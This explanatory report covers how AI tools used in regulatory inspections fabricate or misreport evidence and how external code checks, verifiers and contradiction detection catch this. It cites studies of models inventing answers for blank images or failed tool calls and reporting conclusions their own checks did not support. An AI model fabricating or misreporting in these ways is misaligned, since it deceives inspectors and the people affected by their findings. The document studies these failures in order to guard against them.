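Neither a model's accuracy nor its size reliably predicts this risk. Molmo2-4B scored less than five points below Qwen3-VL-32B with real images, yet it answered almost every question when given a black image. The 90-billion-parameter version of Llama-3.2 invented answers for 76.4% of black images, compared with 45.8% for the 11-billion version. The newer Qwen3 models did far better than Qwen2.5, perhaps because of changes in their later training, but the experiment could not isolate the cause. Some of the invented answers were reasonable guesses from general knowledge, but they would still be unacceptable in an inspection because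 the finding would rest on a photograph that nobody had examined.

Even a good result on black images may not carry over to other conditions. In *OneScene-Bench*, Suhas, Das and colleagues (2026) removed the pictures from questions about which of two objects was closer to a third. Qwen3-VL-32B still answered 63.7% correctly, compared with 85.3% with the pictures, so it must have answered most of the questions despite having nothing to look at. An agency should therefore test its model on the failures its own system produces, which may include a missing attachment, a black frame or a photograph from another site.

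How a mirage arises is less clear. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) propose two mechanisms. A model may answer from patterns in the wording of questions without using visual information, or it may form an internal representation of a picture that does not exist. They trained simple classifiers to detect mirage-like answers from the internal activity of two open models. The classifiers worked best on radiology questions, whose wording offers few clues to the answer. This result is consistent with there being two mechanisms but does not prove it. If both exist, removing guessable questions from the training data would address only answers based on wording.

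Challenging a model's answer may not reveal whether it was based on a real image. In *Conviction Without Evidence*, Felizzi, Causio and colleagues (2026) gave an unnamed leading commercial model 60 image questions from the Italian medical licensing exam, with either the real image or a white rectangle, and then challenged its answers. A bare request to reconsider changed 62.5% of answers with the real image and 51.8% with the white rectangle. A false claim that three specialists disagreed changed 94.4% and 98.1%, respectively.

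Asking the model "Are you sure?" is useless as a check on evidence, because challenging it also made its answers worse. Among questions that it had first answered correctly both with and without the image, 99 of 100 changed answers went from right to wrong. In one case, the model first described a heart tracing as blank. After one request to reconsider, it described an irregular rhythm in the tracing. Two requests later, it wrote that it had perhaps seen something that was not there, and then gave another answer.

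The model's responses mentioned the white rectangle for 35 of the 60 questions, but it still answered 29 of those, although its instructions allowed it to decline. The small sample matters less for this result than for the comparison of firmness, because 29 of 35 is a large majority. If the model had been required to record the rectangle in a fixed field, ordinary code could have withheld the 29 answers.

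### Training a model to decline

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the way developers train these models. Training adjusts a model to reduce its *loss*, a penalty for giving the correct answer a low probability. Let $\mathcal{L}^{*}$ be the lowest average loss that a model can reach by using both question and image, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ the lowest it can reach from the question alone. The difference is

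$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} - \mathcal{L}^{*} = I(A; V \mid Q),$$

where the right-hand side is the information that the image $V$ adds about the answer $A$ once the question $Q$ is known.

The easier an answer is to guess, the less training penalises a model for ignoring the picture. For example, a model might be asked "Is the tank cover closed?" about photographs that always show the answer. If half the covers in the training pictures are closed, ignoring the picture adds 1 bit per question to the training loss. If 95% are closed, it adds only 0.29 bits, because "yes" is nearly always right. Ordinary training sets also contain no blank or mismatched pictures, so training on them never rewards a model for declining to answer.

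The proposed remedy, TIDE, first trains the model to match questions with the right images. It then presents each question four times: with the correct image, a blank one, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of another kind. The model learns to answer the first and decline the rest. Across 15 training runs on ten open models, mostly with 7 to 12 billion parameters, the share of mirage answers to invalid images fell from 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1%. The true rates before and after training are probably lower, because the grading model counted more mirages than human graders did.

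Most of the remaining error came from wrong images of the same kind as the correct one. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four training runs, the mirage rate fell from 0.739 to 0.004 on blank images but only from 0.375 to 0.244 on same-kind images. In the agency's work, a same-kind image would be a photograph of another factory's tank, and a misfiled photograph is more likely than a blank one.

The model also wrongly declines more valid images, with the rate rising from 0.026 to 0.148. At that rate, one question about each of the factory's eight photographs would produce about one needless refusal. In the worst run, on a different model, the rate reached 0.443. This trade-off is often worth making in an inspection because a person can look at a photograph in seconds, but a high refusal rate would soon fill the reviewer's queue.

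In a control experiment, Ahmed and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on questions with the correct image, and its mirage rate rose from 0.447 to 0.964. Training a model on an organisation's own archive of correctly matched inspection photographs could have the same effect. Adding refusals to unanswerable questions about valid images helped little, leaving the rate at 0.773, and the model needed examples in which the image itself was wrong.

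Using instructions alone takes fewer resources than training, but the model rejects more good evidence. Telling the untrained model to abstain when the image did not support the question cut its mirage rate to 7.0%, but the model then refused 38.0% of valid images.

### Checks outside the model

Better training reduces fabrication without removing it, so the surrounding software has to catch what remains. The cheapest place to start is between the tool and the model. Sethi and colleagues suggest converting unsignalled failures into signalled ones at that point, which their results predict would reduce dishonest answers without any change to the model. They have not tested it, but most of the necessary checks are simple. For the factory's file they might be:

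| What the tool returns as a success | What code checks | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory report with one page | Pages received against the page count in the footer | Failed: page 2 of 2 missing |
| Electricity log with 360 readings | Readings received against the 720 hours in April | Failed: 360 hours missing |
| No complaints about the factory | Whether the same search finds a complaint known to exist | Failed, if the known complaint does not appear |
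| Tank photograph in a single colour | Whether brightness varies across the image | Failed: blank image |
| Clear photograph of a tank | Recorded time and place against the inspector's visit | Failed, if either does not match |

Counting the readings in the log matters because a model can add them correctly and still get the wrong total if some are missing. The treatment plant used about 28,400 kWh in April, but a model that received only half the file could add its 360 readings correctly and report roughly 14,200 kWh. A strong model might remember that April has 720 hours, but a line of code will check the number of readings every time.

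The model also needs a permitted way to report that it has no answer. Sethi and colleagues examined the standard prompts of nine popular frameworks for building agents and found that none specified what to do when a tool fails. They then added a short instruction that listed the cases that count as failure and required the model to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before answering. Dishonest answers fell from 97 of 688 requests (14.10%) to 6 (0.87%). When the instructions told the model to verify the data but did not name a failure state, the rate was 4.51% or 6.54%, depending on the wording.

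The instruction worked less well inside other software. It reduced dishonesty from 28.29% to 6.09% with the prompt of CrewAI, one of those frameworks. Code can also use the status line to catch fabrications. At least 99.69% of answers marked as failed were honest reports, while nearly half of the answers that left out the line contained fabrications. A workflow should therefore treat a missing status as a failure. All the test's tool calls failed, so it did not measure how often the instruction would make a model reject good data.

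The instruction also depends on the model's ability to detect that something is wrong. Kaynar and colleagues tested a related clause that told agents to report when data was unavailable and never invent a value. Overall, the fabrication rate fell from 17.3% to 13.7%, but on partial data it rose from 38% to 40%. Fabrication from partial data can be caught only by comparing the amount of data received with the amount expected.

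After the model answers, code can compare the answer with what the tools returned. Kaynar and colleagues built a system that checks whether the main values in an answer appear in any tool output, and recomputes sums, averages and counts from the retrieved rows. If a check fails, the agent gets one chance to revise. Combined with a stronger model that supervised the agent's steps and checked whether the answer had drifted from the question, these checks cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% and raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%. On their own, the code checks on the final answer cut fabrication to 13.4%.

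An early version instead asked a model whether each answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 39 were of correct answers and 46 were of wrong ones, so it could barely tell them apart. Checking whether a number appears in a file is much easier than judging whether an answer is true.

Such checks need strict rules. The check used in the experiment rejects an answer only if none of its main values appears in the tool outputs. An answer giving chemical oxygen demand as 62, ammonia as 9 and an invented phosphorus value of 0.3 would pass, because the first two figures are in the laboratory report. Checking each number separately is better but still not enough, because an invented phosphorus result of 0.5 would match the limit in the permit.

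The agency should therefore require a verbatim quotation for every claim, with the document and page. Code then checks that the quoted words appear on that page and that the pollutant, value and unit appear together. The phosphorus claim fails because no such passage exists. If a model transcribed the scanned page, the quotation may match a transcription error, so the reviewer should see an image of the original line. For a photograph, the model should instead mark the region that supports its claim, such as the edge of the tank where it reports foam. Code can crop the region and show it to the reviewer, but cannot confirm that the foam is there.

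Code should calculate totals from the start. If the model chooses the rows and a program adds them, no one has to look for arithmetic errors afterwards. The choice of rows and the formula still need checking. In the experiment by Kaynar and colleagues, the recomputing step sometimes misidentified which quantity the task required and rejected correct answers.

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks the work of other AI agents. An ordinary program, never a language model, decides whether a claim has passed. The rest of the work is divided among six model roles. One extracts the claims, another lists what would have to be true for each claim to hold, and a third looks for flaws in that list. The other roles propose a test, run it and review the result. The program then calculates the verdict by fixed rules.

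Several of those rules suit inspection files. The role that works out what the task requires never receives the agent's account of its own work, so the agent cannot lower the standard to fit what it did. A claim about an earlier action must match the recorded tool call. Crashes, timeouts and unavailable tests never count as support. A claim that relies on other claims can be no stronger than the weakest of them. If the factory's case summary described treatment as normal because phosphorus was within the limit, both claims would be unverified, since the laboratory result is missing.

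Sun and colleagues tested the system on computer tasks, where it had to pick a successful attempt out of five. In the 36 tasks that had both successful and failed attempts, it picked a successful one 30 times, while a method that asked the same model, gpt-5.6-luna, to score the attempts did so 24 times. The comparison may slightly favor the system, because it allowed ties and a task counted as solved if any of the top-ranked attempts was right. Models still write and review the tests, so a poor test can produce a wrong verdict.

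*PRIME* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) applies the same separation to checking records against requirements. Its system fixes which combinations of checks justify each conclusion before anyone opens the file. A program separate from the agent records every result and blocks any conclusion that lacks a complete combination. For the factory, "the sample complied" might require all three pollutant results from either the paper report or the laboratory's electronic record. With page 2 missing, the program would block that conclusion and direct the agent to the electronic record. In the meantime, it could allow a weaker conclusion, such as "chemical oxygen demand and ammonia were within their limits".

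An agent that could see both the rules and its own results still reported unjustified conclusions in 26.7% of 480 tasks built from public records. In 67 tasks, it did so even though its own record showed a failed check in every permitted combination. A basic agent without this information had a rate of 13.0%, partly because it reached fewer conclusions overall. With the separate program in charge, the rate was zero for all four models tested, which were open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The zero rate follows from the design, because the program applied the same rules that defined the correct answers and its checks read the records exactly.

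The protection weakened when a model had to judge the meaning of a text, because the program accepted the model's wrong judgements as evidence. On 240 such tasks, the rate of unjustified conclusions was 4.6% with PRIME and 4.2% without it. Requiring a second, agreeing judgement reduced the rate to 0.8% but added 1.2 model calls per task.

Wrong rules can also go undetected. Khosravi and Huo used a model to turn a US regulation on reporting clinical trial results into a program that checks compliance, then ran the program on 1,999 registered trials. The program reached 70 conclusions that went further than an independent tracker supported. It omitted the extra time sponsors get for filing certain certifications, and 55 of the 70 conclusions involved such a filing.

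## Finding contradictions between sources

The factory's ledger shows the production lines suspended on a day when the inspector saw them running, and this conflict would remain even if every item in the file arrived complete and a model read each one correctly. To find such conflicts, software matches records that describe the same object at the same time, converts their units, allows for measurement error and tests the values against rules. It then stores both conflicting values with the rule they break. Ordinary code can do most of this when the evidence consists of numbers and dates. Free text usually requires a model, and models often miss a conflict or resolve it without reporting it.

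### Making records comparable

Two records can conflict only if they describe the same thing at the same time. The ledger shows the lines suspended all day on 14 April, so it overlaps with the inspector's note for the 80 minutes of the visit. If the ledger had shown a stoppage starting at noon, the two would not conflict, because the inspector left at 11:40. The same test works for written rules. *CLASH* (Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a study of contradictions in organisations' policies, counts two clauses as contradictory only if both apply to some situation in which nobody could comply with both. A leave rule for faculty and a stricter one for temporary staff do not contradict each other, since they never apply to the same employee.

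Sources can disagree because their measurements were taken at different places, as well as at different times. In one of the test cases by Yang and colleagues, an official sample from a livestock farm's outlet contained 0.87 mg/L of phosphate, while the farm's own monitor averaged 0.31 mg/L that day. The monitor's probe was about 3 m downstream, where other water may have diluted the discharge. The monitor also had no calibration record. Software should therefore store the sampling point with each value, so that a reviewer can see differences in location as well as concentration.

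Matching is easy when both records carry a permit number and an outlet number. When records share no identifier, statisticians use a method that Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published in 1969. For each field, let $m$ be the chance that it agrees when two records describe the same object, and $u$ the chance that it agrees when they describe different objects. An agreeing field multiplies the odds of a match by $m/u$, and a disagreeing one multiplies them by $(1-m)/(1-u)$. If $m$ is 0.95 and $u$ is 0.01 for the street, agreement multiplies the odds by 95. A company name that differs might multiply them by 0.3, for a combined factor of about 28. Software links pairs with a high combined factor, treats pairs with a low one as different objects, and leaves those in between for a clerk to decide.

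Differences in units can create a false conflict between sources or hide a real one. Laboratories report phosphorus either as the element or as phosphate, which is about a third phosphorus by weight. A result of 1.2 mg/L as phosphate is 0.39 mg/L as phosphorus, which meets the factory's limit of 0.5 mg/L as phosphorus. A program that compared the numbers without converting them would report a violation.

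The remaining difference has to exceed what measurement error can explain. The standard error of a measurement is the typical size of its error. For two readings $a$ and $b$ with independent standard errors $s_a$ and $s_b$, the test is

$$z = \frac{|a-b|}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}.$$

Suppose the laboratory measured a chemical oxygen demand of 62 mg/L, with a standard error of 3, and the factory's own test of the same sample gave 52, with a standard error of 4. The difference is 10 and its standard error is 5, so $z$ is 2. Measurement error alone would produce a gap at least that large about 5% of the time. The agency should set its threshold for $z$ before seeing the readings, because afterwards its staff may be tempted to choose one that gives the convenient answer.

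### Rules, and the fewest fields that must be wrong

Once the records are comparable, code can check them for contradictions. Suppose the factory's file also contains an electricity bill, the laboratory's handling dates and water meter readings for April.

| Rule | Values in the file | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A production line cannot be running and suspended at once | Ledger: suspended all day on 14 April. Note: running that morning | Broken |
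| Hourly electricity readings add up to the bill, within 1% | Log: 28,400 kWh. Bill: 28,450 kWh | Holds |
| Sampling comes before receipt, and receipt before analysis | Sampled 14 April, received 12 April, analysed 13 April | Broken |
| Water in equals water out, within measurement error | In: 1,200 m³. Out: 1,050 m³ | Broken |

For each broken rule, the system keeps both values, with the page each came from, and marks both items as disputed. It can work out which combinations of errors would explain the conflict, but it should not guess which value is wrong.

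National statistics offices have long done this with census and survey forms, using a principle that Fellegi and Tim Holt set out in 1976. It is to find the smallest set of fields that could be changed to make the record satisfy every rule. In symbols, let $x_i$ be 1 if field $i$ is suspect and 0 otherwise, and let $w_i$ reflect how far the office trusts that field. The program minimises

$$\sum_i w_i x_i$$

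subject to the condition that some new values for the suspect fields would satisfy all the rules together.

The laboratory's dates show why the rules have to be taken together. The only direct clash is between sampling on the 14th and receipt on the 12th, but moving receipt to the 14th would put it after the analysis on the 13th. Fellegi and Holt's method derives the implied rule that sampling must come before analysis. The dates break this rule too, so the sampling date is the only field that could be wrong on its own, and the program picks it when all fields have equal weight.

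In this case the program is probably wrong. The inspector took the sample during a visit that the signed note dates to 14 April. A laboratory clock that ran a few days slow would have put the wrong date on both receipt and analysis. The principle counts wrong fields, but one cause can corrupt several at once, and a person who falsifies records will usually change enough of them to make the story consistent. Weights help if the agency has grounds for them. If the sampling date gets a weight of 3 because a separate document supports it, changing the two laboratory dates becomes the explanation with the lower total weight, at 2.

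Statistics offices then replace the suspect value, which is tolerable when one wrong correction has little effect on a national total. In an inspection, a single record may decide the finding, so the agency should instead use the result as a list of explanations to check, starting with a call to the laboratory.

### The missing 150 cubic metres

The water rule in the table is a balance test. In April the factory took in 1,200 m³ of water (standard error 24) and discharged 950 m³ through its permitted outlet (28.5). It estimates that evaporation and wet sludge removed another 100 m³ (20). The unexplained difference and its standard error are

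$$d = 1200 - 950 - 100 = 150, \qquad s = \sqrt{24^2 + 28.5^2 + 20^2} \approx 42.3,$$

so the difference is about 3.5 standard errors. If the errors are independent and follow the usual bell curve, chance would produce a gap this large about once in 2,500 balances.

That is strong evidence that something in the account is wrong, but it does not show that the factory released 150 m³ illegally. The water may have gone into a storage tank that was fuller on 30 April than on 1 April. A meter may have drifted by more than its stated error, a pipe may leak, or someone may have pumped water around the outlet. The tank levels are the easiest to check.

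Nuclear inspectors work with the same arithmetic. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which verifies that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, defines *material unaccounted for* as the difference between the book inventory and the physical inventory:

$$\text{MUF} = (PB + X - Y) - PE.$$

$PB$ is the physical inventory at the start of the period, $X$ and $Y$ are the increases and decreases during it, and $PE$ is the physical inventory at the end. Because the formula includes opening and closing stocks, a full storage tank would not look like a loss. According to the agency's safeguards glossary, the figure should be zero at a facility that handles only countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, and any other result calls for investigation. At a plant that processes powders or liquids, a non-zero figure is normal, and inspectors compare it with its standard error. The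 difference alone is not a finding of diversion in either case.

A balance test also misses small losses. If the environmental agency queried only discrepancies of at least three standard errors, or 127 m³, a factory that diverted 50 m³ a month would trigger a query in only about one month in 30. The problem grows with the size of the plant. A plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to 1% has a standard error of 80 kg, while the nuclear agency treats 8 kg as roughly enough for a bomb. The nuclear agency's inspectors therefore also rely on seals and cameras.

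Adding up more months helps only if the errors vary from month to month. If the errors are independent, the factory's gap would grow to 1,800 m³ over a year, but the standard error would grow to only about 147 m³. If the intake meter instead always reads high by the same percentage, its error accumulates as fast as a real loss would.

### How well models find contradictions

Rules of this kind need numbers, dates or categories. Interview transcripts and inspection notes are mostly prose, which models struggle to compare. In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 had the top extraction score, 97.3, but scored only 26.4 for finding contradictions. Larger models did not always do better at finding contradictions, as the fairly small Qwen3.6-27B scored 27.5.

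The gap between 97.3 and 26.4 exaggerates the difference in skill, because contradiction cases are marked more strictly. A model passes an extraction case if it finds at least 80% of the expected points, includes the core ones and makes no obvious error. To pass a contradiction case, it must sort every item correctly into valid or contradictory and explain each conflict. The published example has eight items. A model that sorted each one correctly 85% of the time would get all eight right in only 27% of cases, if its mistakes were independent. The test also defines contradictions broadly, counting mismatched sampling points, which need not conflict. GPT-5.5 wrote the planted contradictions and people reviewed them, so they may differ from those in real files. Even so, a tool that makes at least one mistake in about three files out of four cannot be the only check.

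Models do much better at finding contradictions when they check one claim against one document at a time. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3.5 Flash, for each pair, whether the document supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. Code then reported a conflict if at least one document supported the claim and at least one contradicted it. The method was right on 93.5% of 2,293 examples. It found 90.1% of the conflicts and wrongly reported one in 2.3% of the examples without a conflict. The researchers checked 50 of the errors by hand and found that 28 were faults in the answer key.

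The claim to check was already chosen in those examples, but in a case file someone has to decide what to compare. Five items make 10 pairs, while the 1,755 clauses that Sami and colleagues took from a local government's staff policies make more than 1.5 million. For each clause, their system first finds the 50 most similar clauses. A model also invents a clause that would contradict the real one, and the system keeps the 25 candidates that best match the real and invented clauses together. For the factory's ledger, the invented text might be "all lines were running on 14 April", which would move the inspector's note up the list. For the staff policies, this process left about 31,000 pairs, which a quick screening by a small model cut to 490.

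A stronger model then judged each pair. When GPT-5.1 saw only the two clauses, it found 81 of the 100 planted contradictions and raised 29 false alarms. When it also saw the five clauses on either side, it found 76 and raised 5 false alarms. The extra context reduced false alarms because an apparent contradiction is often a general rule whose exception appears in the next sentence. Giving the model search tools made the results worse. Sami and colleagues suggest that wider searches found unrelated material, which the model used to explain away real conflicts.

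Asking a model to read a whole document and list its contradictions was far less precise. Two models found over 90% of them that way but produced seven or eight false alarms for each one. Contradictions between documents were harder to find than those within one. In the local government's policies, the models that judged pairs in context found 82% to 94% of the planted contradictions within a document, but only 55% to 59% of those between two. The lower figures are more relevant to case files, which consist mainly of separate documents. The system also found real conflicts that nobody had planted, including one between two university policies that require different forms for the same discrimination report.

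People cannot be relied on to catch contradictions that software misses. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites psychological research showing that readers often miss contradictions in unfamiliar texts, especially when the two passages are far apart. Software can at least put the passages side by side.

### How models pick a side

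A model that receives two conflicting items may answer from just one of them. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) studied which one it picks. They gave seven open-weight models a series of numbers and a written summary that pointed to opposite predictions, and made the models choose between "high" and "low". Only one source was right each time.

Without other cues, the Qwen3 models favoured the numbers, while Llama and Mistral relied more on the text. Nearly all the models gave more weight to whatever came last in the prompt. They followed the more recent source fairly consistently, but a warning that a source was corrupted or incomplete had less effect. The models did worst when a forecasting tool contradicted the data, and some were wrong almost every time if the data came before the forecast.

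The models had at most 14 billion parameters, the data were synthetic, and no model could answer that the sources disagreed. Larger models may have different preferences. But any preference for recent evidence is risky in an inspection, because the company may have written the newest document in the file after the inspector's visit. A simple way to check whether the order of the items affects the answer is to run the same case again with the order reversed.

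When a model interprets a photograph, its own expectations can act as a competing source. *Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) tested eleven open models on pictures that defy expectation, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. The models preferred the answer that matched the picture in 64% to 82% of cases. Blurring the pictures or adding noise made these models, and three leading commercial ones, rely more on expectation. Given a blurred photograph of a treatment tank with no air blower, a model could therefore report the blower that such tanks normally have.

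A model can give an official register more weight than evidence it has read correctly. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested this in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* using internet standards, where a newer document often replaces an older one. They asked four models to check answers that cited a replaced standard. Each model saw the titles, dates and summaries of both documents, but no sentence mentioning the replacement. In some runs it also saw a line from an amendment record. For 24 of the standards, the researchers had deleted the replacement from that record, so the line wrongly listed the old document as "in force".

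| Model | Caught from the texts alone | Caught with the incomplete record | Caught with the record and a warning that it was incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 | 17 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 5 of 24 |

Adding the record made every model worse, and the model raised no objection in 75 of the 77 misses. Changing the line to "no replacement recorded", which was true, helped little. The warning restored most of the lost catches for three models, but it also brought back false alarms. GPT-5.5 objected to 8 of 48 older standards that a newer document had updated without replacing, the same number as with no record. The models seem to have responded to the warning by ignoring the record rather than weighing it against the texts.

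The record was still useful, since models with a complete one caught at least 47 of 48 replaced standards. But ordinary code can look up a record just as well. A better design would have code check the record and the model read only the texts, then treat any disagreement between their results as a conflict. On these figures, this design with GPT-5.5 would have flagged 23 of the 24 hidden replacements for a reviewer, along with 8 needless queries from the 48 updated standards.

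The reply format should also include a way to report a conflict. When Shah and colleagues added one, Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 hidden replacements. The other three models rarely or never did, so adding the option does not guarantee that a model will use it.

### What rules miss

Models can also overlook visible defects. In *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026) built a system that decides whether a change to a computer network has worked. It collects readings from the network's devices into a dossier, which fixed rules and an AI verifier both check. The researchers altered six sound dossiers to make 24 versions, each with one visible defect. Some contained a reading that was outdated or contradicted by a later one. Others attributed output to a command that was not on the approved list, or presented a summary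 as raw data.

The 24 altered dossiers had already passed the system's existing rules, because those rules did not cover the four defects. Two AI verifiers, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, also accepted all 24. A small program with rules for these defects rejected all 24 and accepted the six sound dossiers. This is a good reason to turn every known defect into a rule, but the program's perfect score is little evidence that it would catch defects nobody has anticipated.

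Rules also test only whether records agree, so they can miss a false figure that fits the others. If the factory reported an intake of 1,050 m³ instead of 1,200, its water figures would balance. The agency would catch the false intake only by comparing it with a figure that the factory does not control, such as the one on the water company's bill.

### Presuming that the computer was right

In Britain's Horizon scandal, the Post Office resolved the same kind of conflict by assuming that one source, its Horizon accounting system, had no error. Horizon calculated how much cash a branch should hold, and the self-employed subpostmaster who ran the branch counted how much was there.

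Suppose Horizon showed £10,000 and the branch held £8,000. The count could be wrong, the money could be missing, or Horizon's figure could be wrong. A recount would check the first possibility. The third was hard to raise because English law presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes. The Post Office and Fujitsu, Horizon's supplier, held most of the evidence about the system's faults. Subpostmasters therefore had to explain where the money had gone, although in many cases none was missing.

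According to *Technology in Disputes* (2025), by the law firm Mayer Brown, reportedly more than 900 subpostmasters were convicted of theft, fraud and false accounting on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015. There had been 90 convictions in the previous 11 years, so the rate rose from about eight a year to more than 50. The increase was reason enough to test Horizon independently, because the new software was the obvious common factor. It did not prove that Horizon was faulty, since a better accounting system might also have exposed more theft.

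About 555 claimants took the Post Office to court, and a judge accepted their main arguments in two judgments, according to the Post Office Horizon Inquiry. An Act of Parliament quashed the convictions in May 2024. The public inquiry's *Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) calls the ordeal "disastrous". Some people were held responsible for small sums, others went to prison, and some died before they received compensation. The rest of the inquiry's report had still not been published in June 2026, according to Post Office Scandal, a journalist's site.

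Nuclear accounting also compares book stock with physical stock, but when they differ, it treats either figure as possibly wrong. A conflict record for the branch would have kept both Horizon's figure and the cash count, marked both as disputed and let someone search for similar shortfalls at other branches. An agency that lets its AI system rank an official database above an inspector's note is assuming, as the Post Office did on a larger scale, that the official record is correct.

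### When two documents count as one

Counting the documents on each side of a conflict works only if they are independent. Suppose each source is right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and both answers were equally likely beforehand. One report makes its answer 90% likely, which is odds of 9 to 1. A second, independent report that agrees multiplies those odds by 9, to 81 to 1, or nearly 99%. If the second report is a copy of the first, the probability stays at 90%, because the copy would give the same answer whether or not it was true.

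For the factory, a monthly summary and an email from the manager might both describe the lines as suspended from 13 to 17 April. If both authors took this from the ledger, the company's three documents contain a single claim, and the inspector's note is a separate observation. Software can avoid counting that claim three times by storing the origin of each value (who observed it, with which instrument and when) and counting origins instead of documents.

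The origin of a source's information is not always recorded, but mistakes shared with another source can reveal it. Two honest sources will often agree on a correct figure, so this agreement is weak evidence of copying. If two documents both date an event to 31 April, which does not exist, one probably copied the other, or both copied a third.

The same caution applies to using a second AI model as a check. The two verifiers that Zhang and colleagues tested came from the same developer and accepted the same 24 defective dossiers, so their agreement gave no further evidence that those dossiers were sound. A check by another method, such as a rule or a physical measurement, is less likely to miss the same defects.

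Comparing copies of a record can still reveal changes to it. If the electricity supplier's copy of the factory's log differs from the factory's own, someone or something has changed one of them since the meter took the readings. The supplier's copy cannot confirm that the meter was accurate, because both sets of readings came from that meter.

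## Detecting evidence that does not fit the usual pattern

The four quiet nights in the factory's electricity log do not contradict anything else in the file. They stand out only because the treatment plant used about 6 kWh an hour instead of its normal 40. An *anomaly detector* is software that looks for unusual items like these. It compares each item with normal examples and gives it a higher score the more it differs from them.

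The 2026 review of factory inspection from Zhang Hui and Wang Yaonan's group at Hunan University distinguishes a high anomaly score from a fault, according to 科学网. A high score may reflect a real defect, a variation that the specification permits, or an effect of the camera and lighting. A real deviation still has to be checked against the product's specification and tolerances. For example, a scratch 0.2 mm deep is acceptable if the drawing allows 0.3 mm. The review describes systems that record what they have observed about each product and which questions remain open, then choose the next check to answer one of those questions.

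The next check depends on what is unusual:

| What is unusual | Example from the factory | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The object | The treatment plant really did run at low power | Ask the operator why, and look for the cause on site |
| The recording | The meter lost its signal, or a photograph is blurred | Test the meter or take the photograph again |
| The input, for this model | Photographs of a covered tank go to a model trained on open tanks | Ignore the score and have a person look |

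### Scoring the distance from normal

The control chart, which factories have used for about a century, works on single numbers. The agency takes readings from a period it knows to be normal and calculates their mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, a measure of how widely they scatter. It then converts each new reading $x$ into a score:

$$z = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

Suppose the plant averaged 40 kWh an hour in March, with a standard deviation of 2. A reading of 6 is 17 standard deviations below the average, so its score is −17. Charts commonly raise an alarm when a score is below −3 or above 3, which here means a reading below 34 or above 46 kWh. If normal readings follow a bell curve, 0.27% of them will fall outside those limits by chance, or about two hourly readings in a 720-hour month.

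The choice of reference period can determine whether an unusual reading raises an alarm. If the plant had gone quiet for three hours on every night of April, and the agency had calculated its limits from that month, the mean would have fallen to 35.75 and the standard deviation risen to 11.4. A reading of 6 would then score −2.6 and raise no alarm. In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) recalls that process engineers described this trade-off decades ago, with too narrow a reference set causing constant alarms and too wide a set hiding real trouble.

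A photograph has no single number to chart, so visual inspection usually relies on a learned description of appearance. Muhamath (2026), in *ShiftSplit-AD*, tests a common version:

1. A pretrained image model divides each photograph of a sound product into 256 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers.
2. The software stores the descriptions of all these normal patches.
3. For each patch of a new photograph, it finds the most similar stored patch. The distance between them is the patch's score.
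4. It averages the five highest patch scores to score the whole photograph, so that a small defect does not disappear among 250 ordinary patches.

In symbols, if $\mathbf{z}_i$ describes patch $i$ and $\mathcal{M}$ is the store of normal patches, the patch's score is

$$a_i = \min_{\mathbf{m}\in\mathcal{M}} \lVert \mathbf{z}_i - \mathbf{m} \rVert.$$

An intact part in the wrong place can still match a normal image patch. Researchers measure detectors by the chance that a defective item scores higher than a sound one, which is 50% for random guessing. In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, PatchCore, a well-known patch method, reached 98.5% on a standard set of products but only 80.0% on a set that includes missing and misplaced parts.

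### Thresholds that stop working

The software needs a score threshold above which it flags an item. The usual method is to score additional normal items and set the threshold at a high percentile of their scores. *Hypergraph Normal World Models for Logical Visual Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses the 95th percentile, which should flag about 5% of normal items.

A threshold's false-alarm rate holds only while new items resemble the ones used to set the threshold. Muhamath's detector ranked every defective bottle above every sound one in clean photographs. But after Muhamath added digital noise to the photographs of sound bottles, a threshold set for 5% false alarms flagged all of them. A filter for widespread disturbances brought the rate back to 5%. On four other products, however, the filter also removed evidence of defects, which cut the chance of ranking a defective item above a sound one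 from 98.9% to 91.3%.

Other experiments found smaller but still troublesome shifts. In *How Many Categories Are Enough?* (2026), a threshold set on four normal images to give 20% false alarms gave 34% on noisy images. *Auditing Frozen-Encoder Anomaly Detection Across Mechanical Systems* (2026) set a threshold that 0.1% of normal machine readings exceeded. With one of the two models tested, between 0.05% and 16.58% of new normal readings exceeded it, depending on the run. Some changes matter little. In *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026), one version of an inspection model lost 6.7 points of ranking accuracy under one lighting condition and only 0.2 under another. An organisation therefore has to measure the false-alarm rate on its own normal items, under each condition it expects.

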